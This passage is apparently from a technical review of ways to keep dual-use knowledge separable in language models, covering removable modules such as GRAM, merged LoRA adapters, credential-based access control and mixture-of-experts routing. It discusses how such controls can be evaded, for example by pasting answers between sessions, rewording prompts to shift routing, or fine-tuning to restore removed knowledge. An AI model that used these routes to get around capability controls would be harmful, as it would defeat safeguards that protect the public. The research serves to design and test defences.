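Whether the developer can break the a-b-c chain depends on how common its facts are. If only one paper states "b leads to c", the developer can switch that paper off once somebody notices the danger. If every textbook states it, the fact is stored in the backbone, and switching off any one source doesn't remove it. Harmful capabilities built from ordinary knowledge mostly involve these common facts. The developer can remove only sources defined before training, and nobody has shown that the separation survives the later fine-tuning that turns such a model into a useful assistant.

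NULLs resemble a Chinese Wall in one way. Only one source's sinks were active at a time in these tests, so the model could not draw on the special knowledge of two articles at once. Ghosal and colleagues did not design this as a restriction, and each of their questions asked for a single fact, so the tests do not show how well it prevents the model from combining knowledge. A user could also get around it by combining two separate answers.

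### While the module is present

If a developer routes domain B into a module and leaves domain A in the rest of the network, deleting the module has much the same effect as filtering out B. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to a user who supplies B in the prompt.

If the module stays in place, nothing prevents composition. The masks determine which parameters learn from which documents during training and have no effect afterward. The module shares the residual stream with the rest of the network, so the model can combine "a leads to b" from the main network with "b leads to c" from the module when answering a single question. Cloud and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, which restricts where a network learns but not where it computes, so its parts can learn from and support one another.

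Using the module together with the rest of the network also lets the method tolerate missing labels. Absorption works because the module helps to predict unlabelled text, and DEMix lost this tolerance by keeping its domains apart. A developer who trained a module never to work with the rest of the network would probably lose it too.

Another idea is to route only the documents that use A and B together to a removable module, then delete the module and keep both domains. None of these experiments tested this. It could work if the model connects A with B using features specific to that connection, which the module could absorb. If the model instead uses a general skill of combining facts, learned from all kinds of text, deleting the module would remove some worked examples but leave the skill intact. The experiments on two-hop questions suggest that a good part of the skill is general, since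 models answered some questions about pairs of facts they had never seen together.

Some subjects may be impossible to separate. Cloud and colleagues also tried to make a small image network store the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in one half of its encoding and 5 to 9 in the other, and used separate decoders to check the split. Routing worked only when they added a penalty that forced the network to use its encoding sparingly. An ordinary network trained on only half of the digits could reproduce the others, because all digits consist of similar strokes. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, some dual-use capabilities may likewise be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

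Routing could still help control joint use indirectly. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a module to detect when the model uses its capability. In a model with separate modules for A and B, like the models Roland and colleagues built, a system could flag any answer that strongly activated both modules. Ordinary networks provide no such signal. But the flag would show only that the model was using both subjects, not the purpose it was using them for.

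## Models with several knowledge modules that can be switched on and off

A developer who builds a model with one removable module gets two versions of it, one with knowledge of the dangerous subject and one without. To give some users virology knowledge and others cybersecurity knowledge, the developer needs several modules that work independently.

DEMix was an early design of this kind. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. The model uses only one source's MLPs at a time. To test removal, the researchers switched off each source's MLPs in turn in a small model. Average perplexity on text from the switched-off source rose from 18.2 to 28.5, almost as high as the 30.6 of models that had never trained on that source. They warned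 that this did not guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared attention layers had also learned from that source.

In DEMix, each source's MLPs have to learn ordinary language separately. They can do this if every source supplies plenty of text, but dangerous subjects make up a tiny share of a model's training data. GRAM, designed by Roland and colleagues, solves this problem by adding a large shared MLP that is always on.

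### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a core MLP and one much smaller MLP, the module, for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are on:

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *m*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

Here *E*₁ is the core MLP and the other *E*ᵢ are the modules. Each *m*ᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. The label on the training text determines which modules are on during training, and the operator chooses which are on afterward.

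| Training text | Parts that predict | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that is on |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core only some of the time |

The core includes the attention layers and everything else the subjects share. In the main test on real data, the core learned from half of the sensitive batches, so the separation was far from strict. Running general text through a random module trains the core to work whether or not a module is on.

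### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. Like Shilov and colleagues, they convert loss into compute. For each subject, they fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model of the same size as it trains on all the data:

*L*(*s*) = *A* · (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and α are fitted constants. The compute ratio is the step at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss, divided by the step at which it reached its own final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the tested model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

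A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in compute. Suppose α is 0.1, *s*₀ is negligible, and deleting the virology module leaves the loss on virology papers 5% above the ordinary model's. The ordinary model reached that loss after 1.05^(−10), or about 61%, of its training, so the ratio is about 0.61.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which a model can predict without having studied virology, so a ratio of 0.61 does not mean that the model has kept 61% of its knowledge of virology. It is more useful to compare this ratio with that of a model trained on filtered data, which shows how well a model can do without having studied the subject.

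### From children's stories to virology

The first test used 2 million simple children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules in a model with about 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one of them. They also tried to recover the removed topics by fine-tuning on 128 short passages from each.

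| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matched the five filtered models with a single training run. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text, but fine-tuning almost completely restored the unwanted knowledge. Roland and colleagues blame DEMix's poor results on its lack of a shared core. That explains its failure on the four small topics better than its failure on general stories, which made up most of the data.

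The modules visibly changed what the model wrote. One story began with a boy named Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, he found a small, glowing alien in his yard, and with it off, he saw tiny robots working in the fields.

The developer has to choose how often the core learns from sensitive text. When the core never learned from it, the ratio was 0.88 on the topics kept and 0.69 on those removed. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model was better at every topic but deleting a module had less effect. The core also trains with random modules switched on, which can happen too rarely or too often. Without any of this training, its ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all the modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module was always on during training, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without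 them.

In the second test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialized or private codebase. GRAM and LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model both came close to filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed, as GRAM had before. With the virology module on, GRAM's ratio on virology was about 0.98.

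In three sentences that the researchers chose as illustrations, deleting a module mainly raised the loss on technical words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly affected ordinary words. The researchers could also switch a module partly on. As they raised its weight from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose steadily while performance on general text stayed the same.

GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attack was weak. The attack used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1.3% of what the model had originally seen, whereas the one in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model.

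### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. In this test, with 400-million-parameter models, the filter treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model still learned the virology in it. GRAM trained the core and every module on unlabelled text. After the modules were deleted, GRAM's ratio was 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, and 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for filtering. The researchers attribute the result to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

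Roland and colleagues always deleted all four modules together in this test, so the result doesn't show that the unlabelled virology went into the virology module. Some of it may have gone into the cybersecurity module, which was learning from the same text, and an operator who turned off only virology would leave that part in place. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

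They also trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language, which they can pick up from other text, while large models learn more that is specific to the subject. But the ratio only compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

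Resistance to fine-tuning improved with size too. Part of this improvement probably comes from the test's design, because the amount of fine-tuning text stayed the same while the original training data grew about a hundredfold.

The largest model did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to an inconsistency in training. In the smaller runs, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules' updates, and the researchers had compensated by sampling the sensitive text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter run, they stopped the leak but kept the extra sampling. In a separate 200-million-parameter comparison, stopping the leak raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed ones. The smaller GRAM models might therefore have done somewhat better with the corrected procedure.

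All these figures measure next-token prediction. Nobody has shown how GRAM affects performance on practical tasks, or whether the separation remains after the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production models and is not sure it ever will.

### All the modules at once

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 settings, and producing them all by filtering would take 16 separate training runs. Most of the tests used at most one module at a time, so Roland and colleagues also turned on all four. With all four on, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone. When they added up four LoRA adapters instead, performance fell in every category.

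They call this advantage composability and cannot yet explain it, since GRAM was never trained with all its modules on in these experiments. The cause is more likely to be the training procedure than the type of module, because versions of GRAM built from LoRA adapters and from small MLPs performed about equally well in another test.

The test measured the loss on each subject separately, and no question required facts from two modules, so it did not measure composition. A model could predict virology papers and security papers equally well with all its modules on and still be unable to connect facts from the two fields.

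GRAM's design makes such connections possible because all the modules share the residual stream, and written reasoning should make them easier. It is less clear whether the modules could work together without written reasoning. Labelled virology text never passes through the cybersecurity module, so the two modules get little training in using each other's results. In this respect they resemble the models that Balesni and colleagues taught two invented facts. Those models could recall both facts but could not connect them without written reasoning.

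One could test whether a model combines knowledge from separate modules by teaching one module who is married to whom and another where people live, then turning on both and asking where somebody's spouse lives. Researchers have done a similar experiment with LoRA adapters.

### Merged adapters on two-step questions

In *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on marriages and another on where people live. Some versions of the test used invented people. Another used false facts about celebrities, such as a marriage between Barack Obama and Madonna, so that the models could not already know the answers. The researchers merged the two adapters, then asked the models two-step questions and prompted them to reason in writing.

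In the celebrity version, six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered between 1% and 8.8% of the questions correctly. They did much better with a third adapter that had learned the two-step answers directly. This seems to suggest that storing two facts in separate parts of a model is enough to keep it from combining them.

However, the separation may not have caused the low scores, because a single adapter that had learned both kinds of fact did just as badly. With invented people and cities, it scored 0% on five of the models and 3% on the sixth. Chen, Hoang and colleagues mention written reasoning only for the merged adapters, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

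They also prove that adding two adapters cannot produce composition in a simplified model with one layer. The first adapter raises the score of the new spouse as an answer and lowers that of the old one. The second does the same for the city. A two-step question partly triggers both, so the scores change by

*c*₁ · (new spouse − old spouse) + *c*₂ · (new city − old city)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on how closely the question resembles each adapter's training questions. The correct answer needs only the second term, but the model gets a mixture of a person and a city. The proof says little about full-sized models, because a single layer has no later layer in which to use the result of the first lookup. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

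The failure was also easy to fix. Adding facts and two-step examples about other people to the training data of both adapters, with the intermediate step written out, raised accuracy on the celebrity questions to between 73.5% and 95.1%. When only one of the adapters had this extra data, accuracy was at most 35.3%. Examples that used partly different relations, such as where somebody's spouse studies, raised accuracy to between 43.1% and 92.2%.

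The base models could presumably already reason step by step, and training on short, single-fact answers may have suppressed that habit in the adapters. Either way, someone who can fine-tune both adapters can restore the ability to combine their knowledge by using examples about invented people, which don't need to contain the facts the developer wants to keep apart.

### Parts designed to work together

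Some developers separate knowledge to control access but want authorized users to be able to combine it. In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) gave each of three databases its own LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Each adapter taught the model how one database was organized, so it could translate English questions into database queries. A user's copy of the model loads only the adapters for databases the user may see.

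The weights in use were never trained on databases the user may not see, so no prompt can extract those databases' contents from them. This guarantee does not stop someone with permission for two databases from combining them, and the researchers wanted the model to help with that.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues measured error as the number of changes needed to correct the model's query, divided by the correct query's length, so 0 is perfect. Their best method runs the model separately with each adapter and gives every possible next token the highest score that any adapter assigns it. On questions that spanned databases, its error was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for an earlier way of adding adapters. A model that had learned all three databases together, but had seen no questions spanning them, had an error between 0.4 and 1.0 and got at most 1.7% of those queries completely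 right. With training on such questions, it got at least 98% right. The researchers do not report the percentage of completely correct queries for the combined adapters, so it is unclear how often the adapters produced a working query.

Taking the highest score suits database queries because each column name comes from one database, and that database's adapter usually scores it highest. The adapters can therefore take turns without exchanging information. In a chain from a to b to c, the second adapter needs b, which only the first can supply, and this method doesn't pass b on unless the model writes it down.

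*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) connects its parts more closely. It was designed to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organization copies the MLPs of the same public 7-billion-parameter model and trains only the copy on its own text. The public MLPs stay on but do not change during this training, so every copy learns to work with the same MLPs. The copies then become experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses up to four of them for each token in each layer.

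Because private text never changes the shared attention layers, deleting an expert completely removes the influence of its data. Deleting an expert from DEMix did not guarantee this. When Shi and colleagues deleted the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

Separately trained experts can also be more useful together than any of them is alone. On a set of nine multiple-choice tests, the combined model averaged 70.8, compared with 68.7 for the public model and 64.7 for the best of the seven specialists used alone. These tests do not measure whether a model can start a chain of facts in one expert and finish it in another.

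### Forbidding two modules to run together

An operator of a GRAM model could restrict composition by never turning on two particular modules at the same time. Virology and cybersecurity are both on in four of the 16 settings, because nuclear physics and Lisp can each be on or off. Forbidding that pair leaves 12. Operators could also choose narrower or broader rules:

| Rule | Settings left |
|---|---|
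| No restriction | 16 |
| Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics never all on together | 14 |
| Virology and cybersecurity never on together | 12 |
| Virology never on with cybersecurity or nuclear physics | 10 |
| At most one module on | 5 |

Forbidding one pair of modules from being on together removes a quarter of the possible settings, however many modules there are. The rule requires no extra training and does not depend on the model refusing requests. If the cybersecurity module is off, the model cannot use knowledge stored only in that module, however the question is worded.

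This protection would block harmless work that needs both subjects, just as it blocks an attacker's. Someone who secures a virology laboratory's computers, or checks software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, could consult either module but never get an answer that draws on both. The rule is therefore much cruder than a ban on particular combinations of facts.

The DEMix experiments give some idea of what a model loses when only one part can be on. Gururangan and colleagues tested the model on eight kinds of text it had not trained on, including tweets and COVID-19 papers. They ran all the experts together and weighted each one by Bayes' rule:

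weight of expert *j* ∝ *p*(text so far | *j*) · *p*(*j*)

An expert gets more weight if it has predicted the text well so far and if its subject seemed likely beforehand. In the largest model, this weighted mixture of experts had an average perplexity of 17.0, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert on each kind of text. Those figures measure how well the model predicts mixed text, so they may not reflect the loss on questions that need two specialties.

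The rule is also easy to evade if it applies only to single answers or conversations, because a user can paste an answer from the virology module into a conversation where the cybersecurity module is on. Applying the rule to each person, as the Chinese Wall does, would prevent this within one account, but a user who had once chosen virology could never use cybersecurity.

The core creates a larger gap because it is always on. No rule about which modules may be on together can stop the model from combining virology with the ordinary chemistry or programming in the core. The core may also contain a good deal of knowledge about the sensitive subjects, particularly if it was trained on half of the sensitive batches. A ban on joint activation therefore suits dangers that require two specialized subjects. If the danger comes from one specialized subject and general knowledge, the operator's only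 option is to turn off that subject's module.

Moving more subjects out of the core would give the operator more control. In the stories test, Roland and colleagues gave up to 20 topics their own modules. General performance stayed about the same, although removal became slightly less complete. However, 20 modules form 190 pairs, and somebody would have to decide which pairs are dangerous. The developer also has to draw the boundaries between subjects before training. *EMO* (2026) points out this difficulty in FlexOlmo and similar models: subject labels can be ambiguous and hard to obtain, and fixed subjects make it harder to use the model in new fields. It presents a later design that forms groups of experts without such boundaries.

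### Deciding who gets which module

Modules let an operator give different people different knowledge, but the operator still has to decide who should get which knowledge. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that the content of a question is often not enough to decide whether to answer it. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A model can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but users can easily invent one.

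Wybitul proposes that providers verify facts about the user instead. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set a requirement for each. In the paper's example, anyone can ask about basic biology, but users need an identity check to get protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a biosafety certificate to get details of viral surface proteins.

Wybitul's scheme would make it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from separate pieces. An attacker who wants help modifying a virus to escape the immune system can split the request into several questions that look harmless, and a filter that judges each question separately may allow them all. Under Wybitul's scheme, the system refuses sensitive pieces by default, so the attacker needs credentials to get them. The system only has to identify each piece's category, not detect the plan behind the questions.

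Wybitul estimates that even a very crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An existing safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But the burden would fall mostly on people who work with or study pathogens, and the estimate covers only one field. If the pieces of a harmful plan come from ordinary chemistry and programming, the provider would have to restrict far more questions. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that people also need for harmless work.

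The proposal also does nothing to stop people with the right credentials from combining knowledge across domains, because it works by keeping out people who lack them. One risk is that the provider would be able to link people's identities to their questions. Another is that researchers in countries without suitable certificates might lose access.

Providers could also vary access without separate modules. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes models that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a secret password. *Locket* (2025) attaches adapters that make a model refuse to use features a customer isn't authorized to use. Both methods leave the knowledge in the weights. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the internal computation a request can use, which limits what the model can work out as well as what it will say. *Capability-Gated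 Language Models* (2026) develops a similar idea for individual users within one set of weights.

Wybitul suggests using small expert modules in his own scheme that would also act as detectors. The model would turn on its virology expert whenever it needed virology, and an outside program would check the user's permissions and stop the answer if the user lacked them. An attacker who kept the expert from turning on would also lose access to its knowledge. Nobody had tested this design when Wybitul proposed it. GRAM has similar modules, but the operator sets them in advance and the model cannot turn them on.

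Wybitul's detector could enforce a rule about pairs of domains more flexibly than fixed settings can. A user could have access to both virology and cybersecurity, and the detector would intervene only when a conversation had used both experts.

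## Domain separation in mixture-of-experts models

Wybitul's detector requires a model that turns on a virology expert only when a task requires virology, and always does so then. Mixture-of-experts models, which now include many large language models, already switch parts of the network on and off for every token. If their experts specialized in separate domains, an operator could stop a model from combining two domains by blocking certain experts, without training special modules.

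### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts are MLPs, and the router that chooses among them is a table of numbers with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by the token's vector *h* gives that expert's score *s*ᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities process the token (top-*k* selection). The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

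Suppose a layer has four experts and picks two for each token, and that a token's vector has two numbers instead of thousands:

| Expert | Router row | Score for *h* = (2, 1) | Probability | Score for *h* = (−1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | −1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | −5 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.72 |

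The first token goes to experts 1 and 2, so the layer's output is 0.64 · *E*₁(*h*) + 0.24 · *E*₂(*h*). Some models rescale the two weights to add up to 1. The second token goes to experts 4 and 2. Each token uses half of the experts in this example and a much smaller share in real models, so a model can have a very large number of parameters without using all of them for every token.

Without some correction, a router tends to send almost everything to a few experts, and the others learn very little. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing term to the loss:

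*L*ᵦₐₗ = *n* · Σ *f*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. For the two tokens above, the term is 4 · (0.5 · 0.33 + 1 · 0.25 + 0 · 0.04 + 0.5 · 0.38), or about 2.4. Perfectly even use would give 2, so training pushes the router to use expert 2 less and expert 3 more.

Many models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's output. These are meant to learn what is common to all subjects, leaving the routed experts free to specialize.

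Load balancing can work against that specialization. Training programs often compute the load-balancing term over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about medicine, the term is lowest when the model spreads medical tokens across all the experts, including any that might otherwise have specialized in law or chess.

### What experts in ordinary models specialize in

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three open models in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine and law, and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert on questions from each domain. They then listed the top experts for each domain and measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one.

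The average overlap was 0.87 in all three models. For two lists of eight experts, sharing seven gives 7/9, or 0.78, and sharing all eight gives 1, so the lists for two domains typically differed by at most one expert. A few experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues call them the "standing committee":

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Experts chosen per token | Committee members | Committee's share of routing weight |
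|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 2–3 | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 3–4 | 61–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 3–5 | 51–67% |

The ranges cover one early, one middle and one late layer of each model. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee even though its two shared experts should have made one unnecessary.

The overlap may come partly from the test's format. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end with the same few words whatever the subject. But the routing of individual words also suggests overlap. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members in several domains, while chemical symbols and biomedical terms went to many other experts, depending on the context.

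This arrangement is close to the worst possible for a developer who wants to switch off a model's virology knowledge. The experts used most on virology questions are also used most on everything else, and no fixed set of experts handles the specialized vocabulary.

The router's simplicity helps to explain this pattern. Since it only multiplies each vector by a fixed table *P*, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores:

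‖*P*·*h*₁ − *P*·*h*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

Here ‖*P*‖ is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a vector. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves a sharper version, which focuses on the directions in which tokens' vectors vary most, and confirms the relationship in five models. The converse doesn't hold, because very different vectors can go to the same experts. In the four-expert example, (2, 1) and (20, 10) both go to experts 1 and 2.

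The routing can therefore separate domains only as far as the model's internal vectors do. Broad categories do separate to some extent. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a mathematical text and a general web text tended to have less similar vectors than two texts of the same kind, and so tended to use different experts.

Routing followed finer distinctions much less closely. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition problems, written by various reasoning models, and recorded which experts three mixture-of-experts models used to process them. Two solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The way a solution was written affected the routing about as much as the problem did. All the solutions were mathematical, so the experiment provides little evidence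 about whether virology and chemistry would use different experts. It does suggest that a user might change which experts a request activates by rewording it.

Routing can also change between the question and the answer. In the later layers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model was reading them. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. In another model, the patterns for pairs of questions sometimes diverged during the answers and sometimes stayed similar, and it was not possible to tell from the prompts which would happen. An operator therefore has to monitor routing while the model writes an answer to know which experts it uses.

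In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert a token's vector into a list of features, most of them inactive for any given token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable topic or pattern. For each expert in a late layer of each of two models, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, wrote a short description of each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

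Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They would fall into one cluster if every expert had a single narrow specialty, and into about 16.6 if the features were assigned to clusters at random. An average of 11 is hard to reconcile with experts that specialize by domain, even though a broad field such as medicine could easily take up several clusters by itself. Lasy and colleagues conclude that each expert handles a collection of small, mostly unrelated topics.

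They suggest that this happens because of load balancing over small batches and because unrelated topics interfere less with each other. Anatomy and chess openings seldom appear together, so an expert that handles both can use the same neurons for each and apply whichever knowledge the input requires. Anatomy and surgery often appear together, so sharing neurons between them would cause interference. If this explanation is right, ordinary training tends to produce experts that mix unrelated subjects, and switching off one expert would remove a little of each subject it handles.

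*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of whether people can understand experts, and finds that they perform narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. This helps people study how a model works, but such a task doesn't belong to any particular subject. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) try to locate single facts. A model may recall a fact in some languages but not in others, so they compare the routing in the two groups of languages to find the parts of the model that matter for recalling it. This could help a developer find the link "b leads to c" once somebody has recognized it as dangerous, which is a much smaller task than separating two fields.

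### What happens when someone removes experts

Most of this evidence shows how often or how strongly a router selects an expert, but not what the model loses without that expert. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether the router's selections predict that loss.

They used OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and ranked the experts by four common statistics:

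- how often the router selects the expert
- the average weight it gets when selected
- the size of its output
- how much its activity varies

At each of 200 places in a text, they zeroed the output of the highest-ranked of the experts processing the token and measured how much the loss rose. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If a statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked expert should reliably raise the loss more than removing the lowest-ranked one.

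Engmann and colleagues tested whether each of the four statistics predicted the damage. They ran the test at five layers in each model, and none of the 60 tests met their criterion for a reliable effect. The average differences were small and went in both directions. The weight that the router gave an expert for the particular token did predict the damage, but only in the last layer of OLMoE.

Redundancy appears to be a large part of the reason. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts at a single position in OLMoE. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to making the right next word about 8% less likely. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.43, or about 35% less likely by the same conversion.

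This seems to conflict with a test that Wang, Xu and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Suppressing the standing committee in a single layer reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the model often gave no answer at all. But Engmann and colleagues changed the model at only one token, so it could still use everything it had computed for earlier tokens. Suppressing the committee throughout a question is a much larger disturbance. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not systematically compare suppressing the committee with suppressing other experts, so some of the damage might have occurred with any group of experts that receives that much of the weight.

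*UMoE* (2026) also shows that routing can be a poor guide to an expert's importance. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, half of a model's 128 experts received about 40% of the routing, but deleting them changed its average score on six sets of competition problems by just 0.12 points. After a different fine-tuning method, designed to make better use of all the experts, deleting half of them lowered the score by 5 points. How much an expert matters depends on training, so a map of important experts may be out of date after further fine-tuning.

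Finding that certain experts are active on virology does not establish that the model's knowledge of virology is stored in them. The only way for an operator to know is to remove those experts and test the model. If the knowledge is stored redundantly, removing them may change very little.

### Training experts to separate by domain

Roland and colleagues also consider the specialization that emerges in learned routers too unreliable for access control, so GRAM uses labels instead. An earlier version of their method used experts where GRAM uses modules. *EMO* keeps the learned router and uses no subject labels.

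*EMO* relies on the fact that most documents stick to one subject. During training, every token in a document must choose its experts from the same pool. To pick the pool, the program averages the router's probabilities over the whole document and takes the *d* experts with the highest averages. It sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest:

*p̂*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ, with the sum over the experts in the pool

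Suppose the two tokens in the four-expert example formed a document with a pool of two experts. The experts' average probabilities across the two tokens are 0.33, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.38, so the pool consists of experts 1 and 4. Both tokens have to use these two, although expert 2 had the second-highest probability for each token. For the first token, expert 1 has a weight of 0.95 and expert 4 has 0.05.

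Ordinary load balancing would spread each document over all the experts, so *EMO* computed the balancing term over many documents at once. This lets tokens within a document share a pool of experts, while different documents use different experts. *EMO* also varied the pool's size at random from one document to the next, because a model trained with a single size worked poorly with any other.

*EMO* trained a model with 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion for any given token, on a trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. The paper compared this model with a standard one that had the same architecture and training data, grouping tokens by their routing to see what the experts had learned. The standard model's groups were grammatical, such as prepositions and definite articles, so the tokens of a health article were scattered across many groups.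 The *EMO* model's groups had themes such as health, news reporting and US politics, and most of an article's tokens fell into the same group.

The team then kept only the experts that a subject used most and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, *EMO* | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

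One worked example from a subject was enough to pick the experts for that subject. Training can therefore produce a model whose experts form usable groups by subject, so the findings of the 2026 studies of ordinary models reflect how those models are usually trained more than a limit of the architecture.

The test shows that a model can do biology with only its biology experts. An operator who wants to withhold biology, however, needs to know that the model *can't* do biology without them, and the test doesn't show that. The same knowledge may also be in other groups, in the shared expert, or in the attention layers, which were trained on every document. *EMO*'s developers built it mainly so that people could run a small part of it on cheaper hardware. Their paper mentions switching off biomedical experts as a future possibility but doesn't test it.

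Monet, a design from 2025, takes specialization much further by using 262,144 experts per layer. No model could store that many complete MLPs, so Monet assembles each expert from two parts and stores 512 versions of each part, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. With so many experts, each can hold a very narrow piece of knowledge. The Monet paper reports that different experts hold largely separate knowledge, and that subjects or languages could be removed, or toxic output reduced, without harming the model's general performance.

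*EMO* lacks a test in that direction. Narrow experts also let a developer remove part of a field and keep the rest. But the developer has to find all the experts that belong to the unwanted part, and the work of Engmann and colleagues suggests that routing alone may not identify them reliably. A model that fails questions about a subject after losing some experts may also relearn the subject quickly, as models often do after ordinary unlearning.

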